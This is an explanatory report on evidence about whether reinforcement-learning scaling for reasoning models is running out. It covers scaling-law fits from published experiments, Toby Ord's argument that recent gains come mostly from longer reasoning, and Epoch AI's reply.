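# Signs that reinforcement learning scaling for reasoning models is running out

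## What would it mean for RL scaling to run out?

A reasoning model is a large language model that works through a problem in writing, often at great length, before it answers. OpenAI made such models popular with o1-preview in September 2024. Since then, AI developers have improved them by using fast-growing amounts of computation for reinforcement learning (RL), a late stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training program reinforces the successful ones. RL scaling means raising that computation by large multiples from one model to the next. For example, OpenAI's o3 came out four months after o1 and took ten times as much training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, says this figure almost certainly refers to the RL stage alone. People who ask whether RL scaling can continue may have different limits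 in mind.

### Two stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large body of text, and picks up broad knowledge along the way. RL starts from the resulting base model.

The best-documented case is R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the order of training. An earlier model, R1-Zero, built on the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, reasoned well but mixed languages and wrote text that was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, ran RL, trained the model on a filtered set of worked answers, and then ran RL again, partly to make it more helpful and less harmful. A finished model may therefore have gone through RL more than once, with other training in between, so a single figure for its RL compute (all the computation used for RL, including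 writing the attempts) is always somewhat imprecise.

### One step of RL

An environment is the setting in which a model acts during RL, and a task is one objective in it with a grader attached. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at environment startups and AI developers, give the example of a code repository with a bug, where the model edits the code and the grader runs the tests. In another environment, a copy of a spreadsheet program, the model must build a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares it with a reference solution. Most mathematics problems need only a question and a known answer, without an environment.

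Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics, and their standard setup gives a sense of the quantities. The training program draws 48 problems. The model writes 16 attempts at each, 768 in all, with room for 12,288 tokens of thinking and 2,048 tokens of solution per attempt. The grader gives each attempt a reward, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program then measures each attempt against the others at the same problem:

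advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of all 16 attempts

If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. (GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, also divides by the spread of the rewards, giving roughly +1.7 and −0.6.) The program then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less so. It repeats this cycle with more problems, thousands of times in a long run.

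Because of this subtraction, if all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 tries. One person suggested discarding a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. A task is useful only from when the model can sometimes solve it until the model has mastered it, so RL uses up its training tasks as the model improves.

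### Why the models reason at length

DeepSeek rewarded R1 only for correct final answers, not for good intermediate steps, according to a primer from Epoch AI. R1 still learned to write long chains of reasoning. Attempts that break a problem into parts or catch an error halfway tend to reach the right answer more often, so each update makes the model more likely to write that way. Telling an older model to think longer helps much less. With the original GPT-4, the gains from longer reasoning tailed off sharply.

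RL therefore improves a model partly by teaching it to make good use of more inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that most of the gain in the first move from base models to reasoning models came this way. In his account, RL training notably improved performance at a fixed length of reasoning, but the ability to use chains of thought about 30 times longer improved it much more. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that o1 improved both with more RL and with more time spent thinking.

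Developers can also control how long a model reasons. Meta added a penalty on thinking time to the reward for its Muse Spark model (*Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). On some tests the model first improved by thinking longer, then compressed its reasoning into far fewer tokens, then lengthened it again and scored higher still. Without knowing how long each model thought, a reader can't tell how much of the difference between two models' scores comes from thinking time.

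### Why compute comes in tenfold steps

Scores tend to rise by similar amounts each time training compute increases tenfold, so researchers plot compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal distance stands for a tenfold increase. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, illustrated the pattern with round numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. The natural measure of whether RL scaling still works is the improvement for each tenfold increase in RL compute, or the gain per tenfold.

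In Amodei's example, each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points. The first 20 points cost an extra $9 million, and the next 20 cost an extra $90 million. Returns per dollar fall steeply even when the gain per tenfold increase holds steady, so the higher cost of recent gains is not evidence of saturation.

### Why RL could grow so fast

In the same essay, Amodei wrote of the RL stage, "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." He added that every developer was still spending little on it and that companies were racing to scale that spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. This described the situation in January 2025 and is now out of date, but it helps explain the two years that followed.

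RL initially used a small share of training compute. Khatri and colleagues put the RL training of R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. If RL accounts for 1% of the cost of training, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only 9%. Ord estimated in October 2025 that RL compute had by then grown about a millionfold while total training cost had at most doubled. Developers could therefore increase RL compute tenfold many times at little extra cost. No developer could have kept up that pace for pretraining, where each tenfold increase in compute raises the cost tenfold.

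### Three ways to run out

Returns flatten, or saturate in the strict sense, when each tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance much less than the one before. For example, one tenfold increase might lift a pass rate from 40% to 50%, the next to 52%, and a third to 52.5%. The scores are approaching a ceiling, the level that a given RL method, model and set of tasks would approach with unlimited compute. Instead of adding compute, the developer then has to change something that sets the ceiling, and sometimes a small change is enough. Khatri and colleagues raised their estimated ceiling from a 52% pass rate to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the last layer of the model.

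Budget catch-up is a limit on spending. RL compute has become a large share of all training compute, so it cannot keep growing faster than the total. A developer that already spends as much on RL as on pretraining cannot multiply RL by ten without multiplying the whole cost of training by more than five. Epoch AI expected that once RL caught up, its growth would fall from tenfold every few months to the rate of training compute overall, about fourfold a year. More RL would still improve the model, but the developer could not afford to add it as quickly without more money and chips, or an algorithm that gets the same result from less compute.

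Another possibility is a task shortage, in which there are too few good, varied, gradable tasks to make use of more RL compute. A model that already solves nearly every problem in its training set learns little from another pass through them, however many chips the developer adds. Writing harder and more varied tasks requires domain experts, quality control and graders that resist cheating. Barber and Denain's interviewees described that work as slow to expand. One founder told them that the hard part was managing experts and checking their output, not finding them.

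These conditions are easy to confuse. Khatri and colleagues scaled compute by running repeatedly through the same set of about 53,000 problems. Such a run could level off because the method has reached its limit or because the model has learned what it can from those problems. Training on new, harder problems would distinguish the two, since it would restart progress if the problems were the limit and do little if the method was. Budget catch-up resembles flattening returns when someone plots scores by date, because gains per year shrink as compute grows more slowly, even though the gain per tenfold increase in compute has not changed. A developer that is short of tasks but buys more chips will waste most of them, and one that abandons a working method because it is short of chips gives up further gains.

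### RL and AI progress as a whole

AI could keep improving under any of these conditions. Amodei's essay describes a steady stream of technical improvements that each cut the cost of training to a given result, often by a factor of about 1.2 and occasionally by ten. Meta tracks pretraining, RL and thinking time as separate axes of scaling. It reports that its rebuilt pretraining matches the capabilities of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick model with less than a tenth of the compute, and that letting several agents work on a problem in parallel brings further gains. A developer with these other sources of improvement could stop gaining anything from more RL and still release a better model on schedule. Epoch AI suggested early on that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress in reasoning models, with extra RL compute contributing little.

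A stall in pretraining might also slow overall progress and hide the fact that RL scaling was still working as well as ever. Benchmark records and release announcements reflect all these sources of progress together, so they are late and imprecise evidence about any one of them.

### Leading indicators and the test they face

That is the reason to look for leading indicators, which are observable signs that change before overall progress visibly slows. A falling gain from each tenfold increase in RL scale would be one, if anyone outside the company could measure it. Changes in what developers spend money on, or in how often they release models, are also candidates.

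Many changes in AI development have nothing to do with saturation, so for each possible sign we need to ask whether we would see it even if RL were not saturating. Suppose a developer doubles its purchases of training environments. It may have exhausted its old tasks, or it may have found that RL works so well that it wants to apply it to accounting and customer service as well as code. If the purchases are about equally probable in both cases, they are almost no evidence of saturation, however large they are. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing a sign if RL is saturating, divided by the probability of seeing it if RL is not. A sign with a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

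This test is hard for outsiders to apply because frontier developers publish almost no RL compute figures. OpenAI's chart of o1's progress has a compute axis with the numbers removed. Meta's curve for Muse Spark counts RL steps, which vary in size. Khatri and colleagues generated 768 attempts per step, while *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 8,192. In a February 2026 interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said to Amodei that RL has no publicly known scaling law. Amodei replied that Anthropic sees scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time across many kinds of RL tasks, but he gave no compute figures. He is in a position to know, but his company's value depends on the answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the public data on RL scaling thin and warns against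 drawing firm conclusions from slopes read off unlabelled charts.

Estimates of RL compute disagree even when a developer is unusually open. Khatri and colleagues cite a figure of 3.75% of pretraining compute for R1-Zero, while Epoch AI's newsletter has put the RL compute of R1 at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations), or some 20% of pretraining. The two figures cover different models, and the second is a reconstruction with wide uncertainties. RL compute is hard to estimate partly because RL consists mostly of generating attempts, which uses chips less fully than pretraining does. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that RL achieves 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, so even when the number of GPU-hours is known, the operation count is uncertain by a factor of four.

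An observer also can't infer how much RL compute a model used from how capable it is. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning achieved impressive scores after an RL stage that used, by Epoch AI's estimate, less than 0.01% of its pretraining compute. Before that stage, Microsoft had trained it on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, so much of the relevant RL had taken place at another company. Public curves of scores against known compute come mainly from smaller-scale research, such as that of Khatri and colleagues, who ran most of their experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters.

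## What does saturation look like when an RL run can be measured?

Unlike outside observers, researchers who run their own experiments can raise RL compute by known amounts, hold the base model and the tasks fixed, and record the score along the way. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours of training, most of it on their 8-billion-parameter model, and found one formula that fits the resulting curves. The formula defines flattening returns exactly. Their data also show how far a run has to go before anyone can tell where it will level off.

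### A law with a ceiling

The score is the pass rate, the share of attempts that reach the right answer, on problems kept out of training. Khatri and colleagues describe its growth as follows:

R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute spent so far, in GPU-hours. R_C is the pass rate at that point and R_0 is the pass rate before RL, so the left side is the improvement from RL. A is the ceiling on the pass rate, so A − R_0 is the largest possible improvement. C_mid is the compute at which the run reaches half of that improvement, because the denominator is then 2. The exponent B controls how abruptly the curve climbs and levels off. The formula holds for one model and one set of training problems.

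On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve is S-shaped, or sigmoid. If B = 1, the run has 24% of its possible gain at about a third of C_mid and 76% at about three times C_mid, so this tenfold increase in compute yields 52% of the total. The next tenfold increase adds 21% of the total, and the one after that adds 3%. If RL could raise the pass rate by 40 points altogether, the three increases would add about 21, 8 and 1 points.

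Most of the curves that Khatri and colleagues measured flattened faster than this. The exponent for a standard run of their final recipe, ScaleRL, was 1.92.

| Tenfold increase in RL compute | Share of total gain if B = 1 | Share of total gain if B = 1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 to 0.3 times C_mid | 21% | 10% |
| 0.3 to 3 times C_mid | 52% | 80% |
| 3 to 30 times C_mid | 21% | 10% |
| 30 to 300 times C_mid | 3% | 0.1% |

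With an exponent near 2, a developer gets very little warning of saturation. One tenfold increase brings four-fifths of the recipe's total possible gain, the next brings a tenth, and almost no gain remains after that. Exponents for mathematics ranged from 1.65 to 2.44 across the larger experiments. In a run that mixed mathematics with programming, the exponent for programming was only 1.09, so saturation may be more gradual for programming, though this is based on a single curve.

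Near C_mid, the S-curve is close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Amodei's statement that Anthropic's scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time is therefore compatible with a later ceiling, as is any published curve that covers only one or two tenfold increases.

### Predicting the second half of a run

In their standard setup, Khatri and colleagues used 80 GPUs, 64 to write attempts and 16 to update the model. They set aside 1,000 of their roughly 53,000 problems and measured the pass rate on them every 100 updates, with 16 attempts per problem. They left out of the fit roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems, because the pass rate climbs almost in a straight line during that period. To fit the rest, they tried ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80 in small steps and 100 values of C_mid, found the best B for each pair, and kept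 the combination with the smallest error.

The main test was a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000, which gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the rest of the run followed the predicted curve closely. Refitting the formula to the whole run gave a ceiling of 0.655. They repeated the test on Scout, a larger model from Meta's Llama 4 family, using the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict the curve up to 45,000, and the prediction held again.

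This is good evidence for the shape of the curve, but the prediction was easier than it sounds because the data used for each fit already included most of the bend. The fitted values for the long run were about 10,900 GPU-hours for C_mid and 1.70 for B. With those values, the formula gives 93% of the possible gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% at 100,000. The corresponding figures were 90% and 98% for the Scout run, and 90% and 97% for the shorter 8B runs, which Khatri and colleagues fitted up to 8,000 GPU-hours and extended to 16,000. The experiments show that a curve that has started to flatten keeps flattening in a predictable way, but not that anyone can forecast a ceiling while the curve is still steep.

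The estimated ceiling depends heavily on the formula. Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, which for a pass rate would be R_C = A − D / C^B, with D a constant. Each doubling of compute shrinks the remaining distance to the ceiling by the same proportion. When Khatri and colleagues fitted this to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, they got a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. When they left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours, the estimate fell to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. The power law gave the right answer only when they restricted the fit to between 30,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours, where the two formulas are nearly identical.

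So halfway through a very long run, with a clean measurement every 100 updates, one reasonable analyst could have estimated the ceiling at 0.645 and another at 1.0, and only the second half of the run settled the question.

### Why an early curve hides its ceiling

Two hypothetical runs both start from a pass rate of 0.2 and have B = 1. The low-ceiling run has A = 0.6 and C_mid = 10. The high-ceiling run has A = 0.9 and C_mid = 19. The units of compute don't matter.

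| RL compute | Low-ceiling run (A = 0.6) | High-ceiling run (A = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

At a compute of 2, the runs are indistinguishable. At 5 they differ by just over one point, about as much as the fitted ceilings of three identical ScaleRL runs varied by chance. At 100 they differ by more than 22 points.

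When C is much smaller than C_mid, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the improvement is roughly (A − R_0) × (C / C_mid)^B. The early part of a curve therefore shows only the ratio of the possible gain to C_mid, which is 0.4 / 10 = 0.040 for one run and 0.7 / 19 = 0.037 for the other. Because these ratios are so close, the two curves look alike until the run with the lower ceiling approaches its midpoint and starts to bend.

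Khatri and colleagues observed this in real runs. Letting the 8B model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt, instead of about 14,000, raised C_mid from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours, so the run looked worse at first. It later overtook the shorter-reasoning run and approached a ceiling of 0.645 instead of 0.61. Larger batches also looked worse early and better late. A developer who compares recipes in short runs can easily discard the one with more room to improve.

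### Ceilings belong to recipes

A recipe is how a developer runs RL, from the update rule to the batch size to the number format. The clearest evidence that the recipe affects the ceiling is that a change in arithmetic precision raised Khatri and colleagues' estimate of it from 0.52 to 0.61. The GPUs that generate the attempts and the GPUs that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update rule divides one of these probabilities by the other to correct for changes in the model since it generated the attempt, so small numerical errors directly affect the training signal. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer on both sets of GPUs removed much of the error.

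Rounding was a good part of what held this model to 52%, though someone who had seen only the earlier curve might have concluded that RL could not improve it further. The nine-point jump is less certain than the result from the 100,000 GPU-hour run. Both estimates behind it come from runs of only a few thousand GPU-hours, because the unimproved recipe became unstable beyond about 3,500.

The size of the effect also depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed their improvements one at a time from the combined recipe, dropping the precision fix made little difference to the 8B model. Most of the other removals also changed the ceiling by no more than the 0.02 margin of error, and mainly affected how quickly the run reached it. The precision fix did help on Scout, though. It seems that the original recipe was fragile and that any of several repairs could make up for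 much of the weakness.

Some changes raised even the improved recipe's ceiling. Longer reasoning raised it from 0.61 to 0.645, and so did increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048. Scout reached 0.71 and overtook the 8B model with a sixth of the RL compute. While building the recipe, Khatri and colleagues also found that the estimated ceiling rose if they stopped training on problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

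Given these results, a single flat curve is weak evidence about RL in general, because a bug fix or a bigger batch may start it rising again. But every well-tuned variant of the 8B mathematics run that Khatri and colleagues tried had a ceiling between 0.585 and 0.645, and only the larger model clearly exceeded that range. For the 8B model on these problems, better recipes seem to converge on a limit.

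A run can also stop improving because it breaks. When more than about 10% of attempts were cut off at the length limit, training usually became unstable, and the pass rate fell and did not recover on its own. The recipe modelled on DeepSeek's broke down this way after about 6,000 GPU-hours. On a chart with few data points, such a breakdown could look like saturation.

### Larger models and a law without a ceiling

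Model size is the main subject of Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They ran RL on mathematics problems with the Qwen2.5 family of open models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and fine-tuned 63 models in all. They measured the failure rate L, which is 1 minus the pass rate, on 500 held-out problems, and described it with a power law:

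log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N_0 / N)

N is the number of parameters and E(N) is a constant for each model size. The learning efficiency, k(N), determines how much of the remaining failure each tenfold increase in compute removes. It grows with model size but levels off towards a maximum, K_max. N_0 is the model size at which k(N) reaches half of K_max.

One of Tan and colleagues' fits for the base models has K_max = 0.135 and N_0 = 13.1 billion. With those values, a tenfold increase in RL compute removes about 10% of the remaining failures for a 7B model, 20% for a 32B model and 23% for a 72B model. The limit for an infinitely large model is 27%. Bigger models get more from each unit of RL, but the advantage grows slowly beyond about 32 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues use "saturation" in their abstract to mean this slowing gain from model size, not flattening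 returns to RL compute.

For a fixed model, their law sets no limit below a perfect score. A 72B model that fails 60% of the problems would fail about 46% after one tenfold increase in compute, 35% after a second and 27% after a third. The gains shrink gradually, from 14 points to 11 to 8. Under the sigmoid with B = 1.92, a tenfold increase can yield an eighth of the gain from the previous one.

The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they studied different parts of training. Tan and colleagues trained for about 100 updates with 512 problems in each, or roughly one pass through their training set. Khatri and colleagues left the first pass out of their fits because it doesn't follow the S-curve. A power law may describe the climb well without reliably predicting the plateau.

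In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fit the same data with an S-shaped formula, in which the failure rate levels off above zero however much data the model trains on. This formula also fits closely, and it predicts the rest of a run well from the first 30% of the updates. They present it as an alternative for future work because the data don't determine several of its terms. Their experiments are therefore consistent with either a ceiling or no ceiling, so the power law isn't evidence that RL returns continue indefinitely.

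Tan and colleagues also tested whether repeating problems does any harm. They trained a 7B model on smaller subsets of the full problem set, making more passes over each subset to keep the total amount of training fixed. Up to 25 passes over about 2,000 problems gave much the same result as one pass over 50,000. At 100 passes over about 500 problems, the model overfitted. A standard 16,000 GPU-hour run by Khatri and colleagues makes around ten passes over a much larger set, so repetition by itself is probably not what flattened their curves. But Tan and colleagues' runs ended long before a plateau, so they don't show whether fresh problems would help a model that has already learned most of what it can from the old ones.

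### Why the curves level off

Both formulas describe saturation without explaining it. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) tried to derive the shape of the curve from how the GRPO algorithm works. They assume that a single number, the model's expected reward, can summarize its state during training, and that this number has a resting point. The version of GRPO they study also penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference model, and in their account this penalty acts like a spring.

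If e is the distance between the current reward and the resting point, their equation has the form

inertia × (acceleration of e) + damping × (speed of e) + stiffness × e = noise

This equation also describes a weight on a spring moving through thick oil. The inertia comes mainly from momentum, a standard training technique that carries part of each update over into the next. With the small learning rates that developers normally use, the damping dominates, and after a short delay the reward approaches its plateau exponentially. If closing 63% of the gap takes 1,000 updates, closing 95% takes about 3,000 and closing 99% takes about 5,000. More updates bring the reward closer to the plateau without changing the plateau itself.

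To a first approximation, the number of attempts per problem affects only the noise. Ghosh and colleagues found essentially the same plateau with 4 attempts as with 16, but less variation between runs at 16. If that is right, quadrupling the compute per update this way would not change the plateau. Khatri and colleagues similarly found that varying attempts per problem had little effect when the total batch was fixed. However, Tan and colleagues got better results from more attempts per problem when they had plenty of compute, so the question isn't settled.

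The theory has some serious gaps as a general explanation of saturation. Ghosh and colleagues take the existence of the resting point from earlier theoretical work rather than deriving it. Their curves match the training reward well (R² of at least 0.91 across three models), but they estimate the plateau separately for each curve. The match therefore supports the shape of the approach to the plateau but doesn't show that its height can be calculated in advance. The stiffness in their equation is proportional to the weight on the drift penalty. Khatri and colleagues used no such penalty and their curves still flattened, so something else must have caused the plateau.

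The diagnostics in *Predictable GRPO* may be more useful than the theory. A flat reward curve can mean that the model has reached its resting point, or that the training signal has disappeared. At each update, Ghosh and colleagues recorded the share of problems that taught the model nothing because every attempt earned the same reward. This share was close to zero early in training and then rose, most of all for a 7B chat model from DeepSeek, where it eventually became substantial.

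If a model solves a problem 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, all 4 attempts in a group will earn the same reward, and so give no signal, about 66% of the time. With 16 attempts, that falls to 19%. At a pass rate of 98%, even a group of 16 gives no signal 72% of the time. If the reward curve flattens while the share of groups with identical rewards rises, the developer has reason to look for harder problems before giving up on the method. The share alone doesn't show the cause, because it includes problems the model always fails as well as ones it always solves. Ghosh and colleagues interpreted the rise as a sign that the model was producing a narrower range of answers.

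Developers can easily record this figure in every run. Outsiders never see it, though it would help them distinguish a shortage of tasks from a method that has reached its limit.

### How far the results carry

Khatri and colleagues' longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, the same figure they cite for R1-Zero, a model from January 2025, but it trained a far smaller model. Tan and colleagues' largest runs used on the order of 10²⁰ FLOP, several thousand times less than Epoch AI's estimate for the RL stage of R1. Ghosh and colleagues worked on a still smaller scale, using models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and a set of grade-school word problems, and they updated only a small set of added weights. The RL runs behind current frontier models are very probably much larger than any of these, so the same exponents may not apply to them.

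The tasks are narrow as well. All three groups trained mainly or entirely on mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and Khatri and colleagues say they have yet to study multi-turn and agentic tasks. Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests but did little for programming or science questions, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A ceiling measured on one kind of task may therefore be a poor guide to the ceiling on others. Frontier developers also add new tasks and change the base model between releases, so their successive models don't sit on a single S-curve. Each may be on a new curve with a higher ceiling, so results could keep improving from release to release even though every run saturates.

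The point at which a run seems to stall can depend on the test used. When Khatri and colleagues used smaller batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, while the pass rate on held-out problems from the training set kept rising.

Work on games covers a much wider range of compute and gives further reason for caution. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained game-playing agents at Google DeepMind with budgets from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. In Craftax, one of their two games, agents fight enemies and explore a dungeon. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴ and beat it again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suggest that extra capacity didn't help for a while because the agents had learned to enter the dungeon and stopped fighting, which was no longer necessary. Someone who saw only that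 stretch would have misjudged the value of a larger network. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law holds for all RL environments.

Whether the gain from each tenfold increase in compute appears constant can also depend on how performance is scored. Zheng and colleagues measured the same agents by average game score and by Elo, the rating system from chess, which they calculated by comparing pairs of agents on the same game level. Elo rose by a steady 220 to 240 points for each tenfold increase in compute between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP, and extending that line predicted the results at 10¹⁸ FLOP quite well. The average score extrapolated much less well, and in Craftax it didn't fit a straight line even within the range they had measured.

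At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Elo line was about 80 points too high in both games. Zheng and colleagues consider this a reasonable error for a prediction made so far ahead. But in Craftax, by their figures, the last tenfold increase in compute added only about 98 points, where the line implied 224. They trained only one network size at that scale, and the ratings at the two scales may not be exactly comparable, so the shortfall could be due to noise or a poor choice of network, or it could be the trend starting to flatten.

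## Is each tenfold increase in RL compute buying less?

The researchers who ran those experiments knew what every point on their curves had cost. For a commercial model, an outsider has to work out the gain per tenfold from whatever the developer publishes. The calculation itself is easy:

gain per tenfold = (new score − old score) / log₁₀(new RL compute / old RL compute)

If a score rises from 50% to 60% while RL compute grows 20-fold, the gain is 7.7 points per tenfold increase in compute (10 divided by 1.30, the base-10 logarithm of 20). If compute grew only fivefold, the same ten points would amount to 14.3 per tenfold increase (10 divided by 0.70). Checking whether the gain is falling requires at least three scores at known levels of compute, which give two gains to compare.

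### What the calculation needs

Measuring the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute requires the developer to disclose how many times more the new model used. OpenAI reported that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Epoch AI takes that figure to count RL alone. Its reason is that the weakest version of o1 on OpenAI's chart had about 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scored around 25% on AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for school students. A model with so little total training could hardly have scored that high.

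The two models also need the same base model. The technical report on Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a pair of open models, illustrates the possible error. On DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long software-development tasks, the previous model, V2.5-Pro, scored 19.0% and the new V2.6-Pro scored 71.9%. But earlier stages of training had already brought V2.6-Pro to 58.4% before its RL run began, so RL added about 14 points. Crediting RL with the whole 53-point difference would overstate its contribution almost fourfold.

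The test has to stay the same too, including the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and passes the results back. Xiaomi trained its model in four harnesses and also tested it in three others, where the average pass rate rose from about 50% to 66%. The gap between the two groups of harnesses narrowed during training, so the measured gain from the same run depends on the harness. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) distinguishes between higher scores that come from a higher ceiling, from a faster approach to the same ceiling, and from a change in the measurement.

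Finally, the models should reason at the same length, since longer reasoning raises scores without further training. Most of the dispute over RL returns is about this condition.

### Ord's argument

Toby Ord has made the most thorough public attempt to estimate the returns to RL at a frontier developer. As groundwork, his *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base model. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, drew a trend line, and measured how far below the line the base model fell. That gap is the gain from RL at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from reasoning for longer, up to 30 times longer on the MATH test.

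| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (contest mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice AIME problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier suggested a roughly even split, based on the reasoning model with its thinking switched off. Even in that mode, the model wrote about twice as much as the base model before answering, a difference Ord's trend line accounts for. If Anthropic started from a better base model than Ord assumed, RL's share would be even smaller.

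The argument about scaling starts from a chart that OpenAI published with o1. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the paper version of his October 2025 essay, compares the chart's two panels, which both show AIME scores. Using 100 times more RL compute raises the score from about 33% to 66%, while using 100 times more inference compute raises it from about 20% to 80%. Both sets of points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but the RL line is about half as steep. Ord concludes that raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute, compared with 100 times more inference compute.

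That figure is rounded. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, going from 20% to 80% takes 3.6 tenfold increases, or roughly 4,300 times as much compute. Ord's rule of four tenfold increases fits the chart about as closely as anyone can read it, but the multiple could easily be off by a factor of two.

OpenAI's launch chart for o3 extends the range to four tenfold increases in RL compute, three from the training of o1 and one more for o3. On a different version of AIME from the one in the earlier chart, the score rises from about 26% to 88%. That is an average of about 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the earlier chart's figure.

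Ord then checked the rule against a different kind of data. If RL is half as effective as inference, ten times more RL should be equivalent to about half an order of magnitude more inference, or roughly three times as many tokens. In OpenAI's comparison of o1 and o3 at different reasoning lengths, o3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. This is the best support for his rule because it doesn't depend on the slope of either training curve, although any improvement in OpenAI's methods between the two models would also have contributed to the reduction in tokens.

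The same comparison between o3 and GPT-5 also gave a factor of about three, on one programming test and one science test. Ord says this would fit if GPT-5 had ten times more RL than o3, but he had no disclosed figure for the increase, so the comparison can't confirm the slope. The result could equally reflect thirty times more compute with worse returns, or three times more with better returns. Ord also infers that other developers do no better than OpenAI because their models are about as good. That inference is weaker still, because similar scores don't show how much compute each company used.

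RL scaling can also be compared with pretraining. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. According to two earlier estimates, one of them from work on board games, 100 times more training compute is equivalent to 1,000 times more inference compute, or three tenfold increases. Under Ord's rule, matching each tenfold increase in inference takes two tenfold increases in RL compute, so a jump of that size would need six, or a million times more RL compute. This result is very sensitive to the rule. The multiple would be about 32,000 if each tenfold increase in inference took 1.5 tenfold increases in RL compute, and about 32 million if it took 2.5.

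The last premise is that scaling RL is cheap only while RL costs much less than pretraining. In Ord's example, going from o1 to o3 raised the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, and gave OpenAI an improvement that would otherwise have tripled the cost of every answer. A chart from xAI suggested that RL for its Grok 4 already cost as much as pretraining. Ord expected perhaps another jump or two from RL after GPT-5, and then no more cheap scaling.

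### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026, Epoch AI accepted much of this argument. It agreed that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve with enough of it, and that RL opens up harder tasks largely by letting models make use of longer outputs. But it doubted the 10,000-fold figure because the compute axis was unlabelled, there were few points to draw a line through, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders don't know.

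The complaint about the axis is weaker than the others. Ord's paper reproduces a version of the o1 chart with relative compute marked on it, which confirms the hundredfold range. Absolute figures are still missing, but calculating the gain per tenfold increase in compute requires only ratios. The shortage of data points is a more serious problem, since a few points read off a chart can support only a rough average slope.

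Epoch AI also argued that the slope has probably improved since o3. It cited Khatri and colleagues' experiments, done at far smaller scale, in which the curve for an improved recipe rose more than twice as steeply as the one for plain GRPO. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently at the time of o1, when RL was a small part of the total cost. Better and more varied training tasks have probably raised efficiency since then.

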